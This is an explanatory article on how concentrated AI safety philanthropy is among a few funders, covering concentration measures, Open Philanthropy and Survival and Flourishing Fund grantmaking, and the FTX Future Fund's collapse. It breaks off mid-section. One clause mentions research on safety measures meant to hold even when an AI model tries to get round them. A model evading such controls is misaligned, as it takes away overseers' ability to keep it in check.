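# Funder concentration in AI safety philanthropy and efforts to diversify funding sources

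## What funder concentration means and how it is measured

The field of AI safety studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to keep systems under human control, and work on laws and standards. AI companies and governments each fund part of this work. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy, in which wealthy people and foundations give money to nonprofits, university groups and individual researchers without expecting a financial return.

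Most of that money has come from very few people. The largest giver is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the second-largest giver but gives far less, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds.

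Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's or an organisation's money comes from a few independent decision-makers, and it is harder to measure than it looks. When concentration is high, one household's change of mind can end a line of research, and an applicant rejected by the main funder may have no other source of funding.

### From donor to grantee

The money pays for salaries, computing power, offices and training. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited applications for about $40 million in early 2025, offering anything from quick grants for access to commercial AI models to seed money for new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists some earlier results. Percy Liang at Stanford built Cybench, a set of tasks used to measure a new model's hacking ability before release. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, develops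 safety measures meant to work even when a model tries to get round them. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact has taught more than 4,500 people in online courses.

Money usually passes through several hands before it reaches AI safety grantees. The original donor is the person or organization whose wealth is being given away. An adviser looks for projects and recommends grants, and a foundation or similar legal entity checks the recommendation and pays. Sometimes the payment goes first to another fund or to a regrantor, which then picks the final recipients. A regrantor is a person who has a budget of someone else's money to grant at their own discretion.

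Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the largest adviser handles grants. An investigator finds a possible grantee and typically spends one to three months on the case, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then writes up the case for the grant for senior staff. If they approve it, Coefficient recommends the grant to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner such as Good Ventures, and that body does the legal checks and pays. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's staff conditionally approved have received funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for a delay or cancellation.

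The adviser chooses between applicants, and the donor's formal approval hardly ever changes that choice. The donor still influences which grants are proposed, because an adviser has little reason to send proposals in areas the donor has ruled out. A 99.5% approval rate doesn't capture this influence, since it covers only the grants that reached the last stage. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures opts not to pursue.

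### Funds, donors and deciders

Funder concentration can be measured by counting the funds, the original donors behind them, or the people who make funding decisions independently. These counts can differ widely.

Funds are the easiest to count, but counting them tends to make funding look less concentrated than it is. In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Ville and Jona found five grantmaking bodies that had opened in 2023, not all of them devoted to AI. Four of the five were committing between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year, but they could not establish how much of this was additional money. Tallinn, already the field's second-largest donor, was the main funder of one of the new bodies, Lightspeed Grants.

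Original donors are harder to trace because one fund may combine money from several donors, and one donor may give to several funds. For example, the AI Safety Fund's money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners including Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Extra donors add little independent judgement if they all listen to the same adviser. By October 2025 Coefficient's partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. If they all simply followed its recommendations, an applicant Coefficient had rejected would have no better chance with them. These donors are probably at least partly independent, since Open Philanthropy wrote that an earlier group of such donors typically wanted only a narrow subset of what it recommended and usually had other advisers as well. One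 donor's money can also be subject to several people's judgement, as when SFF asks several evaluators to assess the same applicants. A big institution, meanwhile, may contain very few deciders. Ville and Jona reported that, in September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who worked primarily on technical AI safety.

Concentration across the field also differs from one organisation's dependence on one donor. If ten institutes of equal size each had a single, different donor, the field would have ten equal donors, but any institute would close if its donor withdrew. If two donors instead each paid half of every institute's budget, the field would be much more concentrated, but no institute would lose all its funding if one donor withdrew.

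Coefficient Giving reported that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source like Good Ventures. It said this can create an implicit match, in which $1 from another donor unlocks about $1 from Good Ventures. If a grantee caps the large funder's share of its funding at c and gets an amount D from everyone else, the most it can accept from the large funder is D × c / (1 − c). A cap of one half gives a one-to-one match, and a cap of one third gives 50 cents per dollar. The match exists only while the cap binds and the large funder would like to give more.

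### The measures

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of total funding. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect how the rest of the money is divided. If one funder gives 50%, the result is the same whether the other half comes from a single funder or from fifty funders giving 1% each.

Economists handle this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. If the funders' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the index is

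H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. Competition authorities usually write shares as percentages, so the index has a maximum of 10,000, reached when a single firm holds the whole market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market with four firms holding 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 2,600. The department generally considers a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. It uses that threshold to judge mergers, so the threshold is at best a rough guide for philanthropy.

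The effective number of funders is 1/H, with shares expressed as fractions. It equals the actual number when all funders give the same amount and falls below it as their giving becomes more unequal. The four firms above have an effective number of 1/0.26, or about 3.8. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament.

A hypothetical example shows why the formula's inputs matter. Five funds each grant $10 million a year to AI safety, and one donor supplies all $50 million. One adviser makes the grant decisions for three of the funds, while the other two each make their own.

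| What one counts | Largest share | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds | 20% | 0.20 | 5 |
| Original donors | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Independent deciders | 60% | 0.44 | 2.3 |

All three rows describe the same $50 million. The row for donors is relevant to someone worried that the donor might go bankrupt, and the row for deciders to a researcher with an unfashionable idea. If each fund raised a fifth of its money from a different small donor, there would be six donors instead of one, but the effective number of donors would rise only from 1 to about 1.5.

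The rise is small because the effective number of funders can never exceed 1/p², where p is the largest funder's share, however many other funders there are. If one funder provides 80% of the money, a thousand new small funds could not raise the effective number above 1.6 unless they brought enough money to reduce that share.

Both measures also count dollars, which obscures the situation of small applicants. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, first published in 2023, puts the median AI safety grant at about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy and $25,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports many individuals. A student who needs $25,000 and an institute that needs $2 million face different sets of funders, and an index weighted by dollars mostly describes the institute's situation.

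### Two answers for 2024

McAleese calculated yearly funding totals from the main funders' public grant records, and added figures for 2024 in January 2025. The totals are meant to cover research on risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, and leave out topics such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

| Funder | 2024, $ million | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | Adviser to Good Ventures and others |
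| SFF | 13.2 | Grant rounds, mainly Tallinn's money |
| National Science Foundation | 10.0 | US government research programme |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | OpenAI's grants to outside researchers |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 | Nonprofit with its own large endowment |
| LTFF | 4.0 | Fund for small grants |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | Company and philanthropic money |
| Manifund | 1.5 | Crowdfunding platform |
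| Other | 1.0 | |
| Total | 111.2 | |

On these numbers Open Philanthropy's share is 57%, and the effective number of funders is 2.8.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) later gave a much larger figure for 2024: $168 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It expects more than $1 billion for 2026. Replacing McAleese's $63.6 million with $168 million, and leaving the other rows unchanged, raises the total to $215.6 million and Open Philanthropy's share to 78%, and lowers the effective number to 1.6.

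Different definitions could account for the whole $104 million gap. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million as the 2024 total for technical AI safety alone. If both figures follow the same accounting, about $122 million went to security and fieldbuilding, which covers courses, fellowships and career grants. Anyone counting has to decide which of these are AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's grant categories don't settle it. Open Philanthropy's grant page *AI Safety Support* lists its $2.4 million grant to MATS in May 2024 under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search limited to the AI category misses a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

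The date of the count probably matters too. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, grants typically appear in the database within a few months of the decision, and sometimes later if the grantee wants to make its own announcement. A count made in January 2025 would have missed some grants from late 2024.

The database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. These donors provided about 15% of all the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across every cause, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. If the same proportion held for AI safety, they would account for about $25 million of the $168 million, or a quarter of the gap, and the 78% figure would overstate Good Ventures' share. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, Open Philanthropy also withholds a few grants for safety or privacy, or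 because the grantee works on contentious political issues and opponents could use the information.

The difference between commitments and payments explains less of the gap between the two Open Philanthropy figures than is often assumed, because the public database also lists whole awards, so both figures are closer to commitments than to payments. A commitment counts in full in the year of the decision, even if the money is paid over several years. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, for example, covered five years. Counting this way is more misleading when such awards are compared with a yearly budget like the National Science Foundation's, or when someone reads one year's jump as a lasting increase.

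The 78% figure corrects only one row, and at least one other row is also too low. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51 million of grants for 2024, nearly four times the $13.2 million in McAleese's row for SFF. Tallinn did not split the total by cause, so $51 million is the most that could have gone to AI safety. By McAleese's count, about two thirds of SFF's grants that year went to AI safety, and the same fraction of Tallinn's total would be $34 million.

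| Open Philanthropy | Tallinn / SFF | Total | Open Philanthropy's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63.6 | 13.2 | 111.2 | 57% | 2.8 |
| 168 | 13.2 | 215.6 | 78% | 1.6 |
| 168 | 34 | 236.4 | 71% | 1.9 |
| 168 | 51 | 253.4 | 66% | 2.1 |

*Amounts in $ million.*

Around 70% seems the most defensible figure for this set of funders, but the choice of funders is open to dispute. The set includes a government programme and a company's grants, which are not philanthropy in the ordinary sense. Without them, Open Philanthropy's share becomes 70% on McAleese's count and 86% with the $168 million. The set also has no row for the clients of Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to large donors.

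The total could be much larger. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The comparison is rough, and Coefficient gave no breakdown. The share may also be higher, because the $168 million doesn't explicitly include policy work, for which Open Philanthropy had a separate team. If the total is that large, more than half the money is missing from public grant records.

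### Double counting and what the totals leave out

Double counting arises when one fund pays another. Suppose fund A grants $10 million, including $4 million to fund B, which passes all of it on to researchers. Adding up both funds' published grants gives $14 million, although only $10 million was available to give. McAleese avoided this for LTFF by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total. This corrects the sum, but it counts the money in LTFF's row, as if it came from a separate funder. About 40% of LTFF's funding came from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The National Science Foundation's row has the same problem, because Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the programme's $20 million over two years. Counting both amounts as Open Philanthropy's, using the 2022 proportion for LTFF and half of the $5 million for 2024, raises the 57% to about 61%, a much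 smaller effect than that of the choice of figure for Open Philanthropy itself.

The largest omission is the AI companies' own safety teams. In 2023 McAleese multiplied estimated team sizes at four companies by typical salaries and doubled the result to cover overheads, giving an estimate of $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). The companies have grown enormously since, so this figure is surely far too low now. Company spending belongs in a total meant to show how much safety research takes place. But independent researchers cannot apply for that money, so including it in a measure of their funding options would make the field look more diverse than it is.

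Government funding comes in large, irregular amounts and is hard to classify. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a new AI taskforce, more than McAleese's entire 2024 total, though that money was not assigned to a single year. University research is even harder to classify. McAleese's estimates of what academia contributes on its own range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on what counts as safety. Charitable grant databases also don't list donations to candidates and political action committees, which come from other sources because US charities may not fund election campaigns. A major donor in AI politics may therefore not appear in any of these tables.

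## 2014 to 2021: how the field came to depend on two donors

In the early 2010s a handful of small nonprofits worked on AI risk, with money from Jaan Tallinn, the investor Peter Thiel and many small donors. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity that encourages people to give where their money does the most good, estimated that the field was spending about $9 million a year by 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put 2019 spending at about $40 million.

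Both totals are rough. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was worth $10 million a year, more than the $9 million total, so that estimate can't have counted it in full. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University. That award is larger than the 80,000 Hours total for the year. Still, the field clearly grew several times over, and Good Ventures paid for most of the growth.

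### GiveWell, Good Ventures and the first AI grants

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar, mostly in global health. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011. They had a very large fortune to give away but little research staff, while GiveWell had researchers but not much money. The two organisations began working together on causes with less evidence but a larger possible payoff. They named this work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became a separate organisation in 2017.

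AI was not an obvious choice for them. In 2012 Karnofsky had published a long critique explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before, for an open competition in AI safety research. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy followed the selection closely and concluded that there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, so it recommended its first AI grant, about $1.2 million, to fund more of them. That July FLI announced about $7 million for 37 projects.

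In 2016 Karnofsky made AI risk one of Open Philanthropy's main priorities, and that August the organisation recommended about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The field gained its largest source of money because a few people at one organisation had changed their minds. With several large donors, its funding would have depended much less on those few people.

### Why few other foundations came in

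Open Philanthropy looked for causes that other funders neglected. A funder that does this will often be the largest in the fields it enters, at least at first. This doesn't explain why other funders didn't follow Open Philanthropy into AI safety.

Some foundations funded work on AI but chose questions adjacent to safety. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and others committed $27 million to a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, which dealt largely with fairness and accountability in systems already in use. That was three times the estimated spending on AI safety in all of 2017. The Leverhulme Trust in Britain came closer to AI safety, giving £10 million for a centre at Cambridge on the future of intelligence. Musk might have become a third large donor, but he co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015 and put money there instead.

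Concern about future AI systems also seemed speculative to most foundations in those years, and few had staff who could judge the research. Once Good Ventures was known to be funding the field, potential new funders had another reason to stay away.

### When the largest donor fills every gap

Suppose an AI safety institute could make good use of $1 million next year. A large donor agrees and will pay whatever other donors don't. If a small donor then gives $100,000, the large donor cuts its own grant to $900,000, so the institute still gets $1 million and the small donor has in effect given $100,000 to the large one.

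The result depends on the large donor's rule:

| Large donor's rule | Institute's income with no other gifts | Income if a small donor gives $100,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Pay a fixed half | $500,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Match other gifts one for one | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

GiveWell ran into this problem with its global health charities, because Good Ventures could have paid for nearly everything the charities needed. If Good Ventures and other donors each expect the other to pay, both have a reason to hold back or hide their plans. In 2015 GiveWell advised Good Ventures to cover roughly half of what the top charities could use and leave the rest to other donors. In 2016 Good Ventures announced it would give those charities $50 million. A sum announced in advance works like the fixed half in the table, provided the donor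 sticks to it.

With splitting, if no one else gives, the institute in the example runs on half its budget, even though the large donor believes the other half would be well spent. With matching, it would get nothing, but that threat is harder to believe, because a donor who thinks an institute is worth $500,000 is unlikely to give it nothing just because others didn't give.

Under gap-filling, the small donor's loss depends on what the large donor does with the money saved. If the small donor values a dollar to the institute at 10 and a dollar of the large donor's next-best spending at 4, the $100,000 does only 40% of the good it seems to do. A donor who valued the two equally would lose nothing, so people who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement had a fair reason not to worry.

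A small donor who understands this should look for a project that the large donor will never fund. If that project is worth 6 per dollar, it beats the 4. This helps unusual projects, but it also makes it hard for the large donor's favorite institutes to find other funders, so their dependence grows because everyone is behaving sensibly. The 2015 top-up of FLI's competition was gap-filling in this sense, though it was small and Musk's money was already committed.

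### Tallinn hands the choice to evaluators

Tallinn backed a method for delegating funding decisions to several people who disagree, despite having the money to build a smaller Open Philanthropy with permanent staff and a settled view of what to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that Tallinn funded. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded that nonprofit, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the delegation method, called the S-process. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly collects and evaluates applications and leaves grant decisions to the donors.

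The S stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described the steps when it announced its second round of that year. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a Recommender, gives every application a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the first dollar would do, then the next, and so on as the applicant's needs fill up. An algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time assigning some money to the applicant that evaluator's curves now rank highest. The evaluators look at the result, vote on which applications to discuss, debate them, and change their curves, and the algorithm runs again. Their numbers are final after the last meeting.

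The funder has a curve for each evaluator too, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct another dollar. In the 2023 round, the funders could also adjust the final amounts.

A small made-up round shows how this works. Anna and Ben have $400,000 to divide among a research lab, a policy group and a training course. They take turns assigning $100,000, with Anna first, and the funder trusts them equally. Their curves are:

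| Value per dollar | Lab | Policy group | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, first $100,000 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Anna, second $100,000 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Anna, third $100,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, first $100,000 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ben, second $100,000 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben, third $100,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Anna uses her first turn to fund the lab (10), and Ben uses his to fund the course (9). Anna's next-best use is the lab again, at 6, and Ben's is the course again, at 7. The lab and the course get $200,000 each, and the policy group gets nothing, although both evaluators think well of it.

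If the committee had averaged the two sets of numbers, it would instead have given the lab $200,000 and the policy group and the course $100,000 each. The first $100,000 has an average value of 6.5 at the lab, 5 at the policy group and 4.5 at the course, and the lab's second $100,000 comes next at 4. Anna thinks the course is worthless, and her opinion would halve its grant under averaging but doesn't reduce it under turn-taking.

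The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately designed its grant evaluation process to favour applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. Evaluators who object to a grant can't block it, but they can publicly disown it, and SFF marks the grant with an asterisk. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, with two asterisks beside its name.

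The funder's curves matter as much as the evaluators'. If the funder trusted Anna more and gave her three turns for every one of Ben's, her third turn would go to the policy group, at 5. The course would lose $100,000 to that group, even though neither evaluator had changed a number.

The coordination problem from the previous section can also recur within the process. Suppose Ben moves first and privately places the same value on the lab as Anna does. If he reports this honestly, his first $100,000 goes to the lab, Anna's turns go to the lab and the policy group, and the course gets only $100,000. If he reports the low numbers in the table, Anna pays for the lab on her own and he can spend both his turns on the course. The lab still gets $200,000, and the course gets $200,000 instead of $100,000. Discussion probably limits such misreporting, since evaluators have to defend their numbers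 to each other, but the algorithm does not prevent it.

### Speculation grants and the separate tracks

A full round takes six to eight months, so SFF also makes speculation grants for organisations that need money sooner. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Individual volunteers each decide how to spend their own budget. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* gave their combined budget as about $4 million. Each volunteer's budget later grows or shrinks depending on how highly the S-process evaluators value the grants that volunteer made, so volunteers have a reason to predict what the evaluators will like.

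In practice, a speculation grant is also how most applications enter a round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add an application directly but rarely do. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the volunteers. Individual researchers also need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money for them, before they can apply.

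Grantees keep a speculation grant even if the evaluators later recommend less. A philosophy and AI lab at the Australian National University had received $480,000 this way before the 2024 evaluators recommended $32,000 for it.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added two panels of three evaluators each alongside its main panel of six, according to its *S-Process Tracks* page. The Freedom Track is for work that counters concentrations of authority and supports individual liberty, and the Fairness Track is for work that spreads the benefits of AI and power over it more widely. All three panels can evaluate every eligible application.

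According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the panels recommended these amounts:

| Panel | 2024, $ million | 2025, $ million | 2025 estimate, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, six evaluators | 11.78 | 14.97 | 6–12 |
| Freedom, three evaluators | 3.29 | 13.99 | 2–4 |
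| Fairness, three evaluators | 2.26 | 1.80 | 2–4 |
| Synthetic mean | 1.69 | 3.58 | none given |

The synthetic mean is a simulated extra evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. In the example above, if it had $100,000 to spend after Anna and Ben had finished, it would choose the policy group. FAR AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, seems to have been in a similar position in 2025. The three panels together recommended about $243,000 for it, and the synthetic mean recommended another $676,000.

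The Freedom panel's 2025 total was more than three times the top of its estimate and nearly eight times what the Fairness panel recommended, although SFF had announced the same budget for both. SFF noted that evaluators often crossed track boundaries that year, so the panel names are only a loose guide to what each one funded. Only $1.11 million went to applications aimed at freedom alone. The Freedom panel is better understood as three additional general evaluators, whose choices Tallinn was willing to fund generously.

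### What the rounds have paid out

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page gives the totals up to 2024. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from SFF's later announcements.

| Round | Estimate beforehand, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 |
| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 |
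| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 |
| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2024, chip security | 1–4 | 4.10 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 |
| 2026, Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 |

The sum is about $210 million. SFF's early rounds were small even for the time. The first was about 5% of 80,000 Hours' estimate of the field's 2019 spending, though Tallinn also gave outside SFF. By 2021 the two rounds together distributed over $19 million, enough to make SFF a real alternative for organisations that Open Philanthropy had turned down.

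SFF's totals include some money that was not new or not certain, and some that went to causes other than AI. The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million in grants selected by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators. Nearly $10 million of the 2025 total depended on grantees raising matching money elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the 89 organisations recommended that year, estimates that about 86% of the money went to AI. For 2026, SFF planned three rounds of $2 million to $4 million each on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, with results due by the end of November.

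Every SFF round since late 2022 has gone over its estimate. The total isn't fixed in advance, so the evaluators and the funder can decide to spend more when applications are strong. This helps applicants in a good year, but it makes SFF's totals hard to plan around.

### Many evaluators, one purse

The S-process can make a large difference for an applicant with an unusual idea. Suppose each of six evaluators has a 20% chance of being excited about a project. The chance that at least one of them is excited is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, if they judge independently, but only 20% if they all think alike. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on how much the evaluators differ.

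The evaluators do disagree. In 2025, for example, the Freedom panel recommended about $1 million for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, while the six main evaluators recommended $12,000. The panel totals also limited how evenly influence could be spread. The effective number of donors in 2025 was 1, and the effective number of evaluators would have been about 9 out of 12, leaving out the synthetic mean, even if everyone on a panel had directed the same amount.

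But the evaluators come from a fairly small circle. Three of the six evaluators SFF named in 2024 served again in 2025, and a fourth, Scott Alexander, wrote in *Open Thread 428* about returning in 2026. Two of the four named evaluators on the main panel in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led MIRI, which had applied for funding. But nearly all of the $1.6 million recommended for MIRI came from the separate Freedom panel.

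It is also unclear whose values the evaluators apply. SFF says Tallinn's priorities guide the evaluators, who are free to depart from them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, described the job as judging how worthwhile each donation would be "according to Jaan Tallinn's charitable goals". An evaluator who sees the job that way can bring different facts and hunches but is still trying to serve one person's aims.

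Tallinn also makes the final decision on grants. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the evaluators later recommended $223,000. SFF's rules explicitly allow this, and a donor who had to give up all control might not take part. The S-process also governs only part of Tallinn's giving. The 2024 rounds totaled about $24 million, while Tallinn reported $51 million in grants for that year, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same period.

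Evaluators can't protect grantees if the donor loses money or interest. That protection requires other donors, which SFF has sometimes had. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was a second funder in the first half of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021). FLI was another in 2023, with listed grants of about $1.5 million.

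The 2026 Main Round had a much larger second funder, Dustin Moskovitz. The published grants total about $29 million from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn, so the effective number of donors in the round was almost 2. Many grantees received money from both. This added no new donor to the field, because Moskovitz was already its largest, but some of his money went through a different set of evaluators, which may help applicants that Coefficient Giving would have turned down.

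The two fortunes may also rise and fall together. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would reduce both donors' contributions to such a round, however highly evaluators rated the applicants.

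## 2022: the FTX Future Fund appears and collapses

In February 2022 AI safety gained what looked like a second donor on the scale of Good Ventures. The money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation opened the Future Fund that month. The fund paid for work on AI, pandemics and other matters that its staff expected to shape humanity's long-term future. It listed four staff at launch, led by Nick Beckstead, a former grantmaker at Open Philanthropy.

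*Announcing the Future Fund* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) set a target of at least $100 million in grants for the year, with an upper limit of $1 billion. The fund passed $100 million within about four months. Its first progress report, in June, listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022). By August the AI total was about $32 million, though some of those grantees may never have received their money.

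The money went out by three routes:

| Route | Grants | $ million | AI grants | AI, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

*Rounded. The staff figures for AI are what remains after subtracting the other two routes.*

Regrantors moved 23% of the fund's money overall, but more than half of its AI money and nearly four fifths of its AI grants.

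### How the regranting worked

A small staff will miss good projects that someone closer to the work would notice, so the fund gave about 20 people grantmaking budgets in February and expanded the group to more than 100 in April. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) lists planned budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars each, though some later budgets were only $100,000.

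A regrantor found a project, dealt with the recipient and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, and usually replied within 72 hours. They largely deferred to the regrantor on the project's merits. They were less willing to approve grants to organisations that other funders in effective altruism already supported, because they wanted regrantors to find new opportunities.

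Regrantors' budgets expired after six months. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how well, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the same projects itself. More than 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form. The fund assigned people to the two groups partly at random so it could compare the groups.

Influence within the programme was more concentrated than the number of regrantors suggests. By mid-June more than half of them had made no grants, and the group had used $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 accounted for $23 million of that. The largest, $5 million to the nonprofit Ought for an AI research assistant called Elicit, equalled nearly half of what regrantors gave to AI.

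### Why it looked like two independent donors

At its early pace, the Future Fund would have given away about $400 million in a full year. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million across all its causes in 2022. About 30% of its funding up to then had gone to what it called longtermist work, mainly AI risk, pandemics and building the community around them. The same share of the 2022 total would be about $195 million. The true figure was probably higher because this work was growing, but the Future Fund was clearly a longtermist donor of similar size.

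Open Philanthropy expected the Future Fund to become the larger funder of the two. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, later admitted that Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for global catastrophic risks by more than half. Open Philanthropy must therefore have expected more than half of that money to come from Bankman-Fried.

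Dustin Moskovitz was also optimistic about FTX's arrival. In a 2024 comment on an Open Philanthropy announcement that Good Ventures would stop funding some areas, he recalled that when FTX arrived "it felt like plurality was happening". A commenter replied that treating FTX and Open Philanthropy as enough plurality had been a mistake. Moskovitz answered that he hadn't thought it was sufficient but had seen it as "momentum".

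That was a reasonable reading of the donors, since the two fortunes had separate owners and came from different businesses. The people choosing grants were less independent. Beckstead had come from Open Philanthropy, and most of the promising applications to the open call came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas. The fund had hoped to attract applications from technology founders it didn't know, but few applied.

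### November 2022

Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX in early November, and the company collapsed within days. It couldn't pay them because much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, citing possible "deception or dishonesty" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The team warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

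Some grantees had hired staff or turned down jobs because they had been promised grants, and those promises were now worthless. Others had received their grants but didn't know whether they could keep the money. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that found both groups at leading universities, including researchers who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

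A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company paid out before it failed, so that creditors share the losses more evenly. Lawyers call this a clawback. Payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy are the easiest to recover. The estate can also recover money that the company gave away while insolvent in about the previous two years without getting fair value in return, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years.

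### What grantees gave back

The estate recovered about $70 million in FTX donations to all causes from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to a forum post on the *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate's lawyers thought the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing, but the post's author knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received demand letters.

The outcome for an organisation depended heavily on how much it had already spent and who else supported it:

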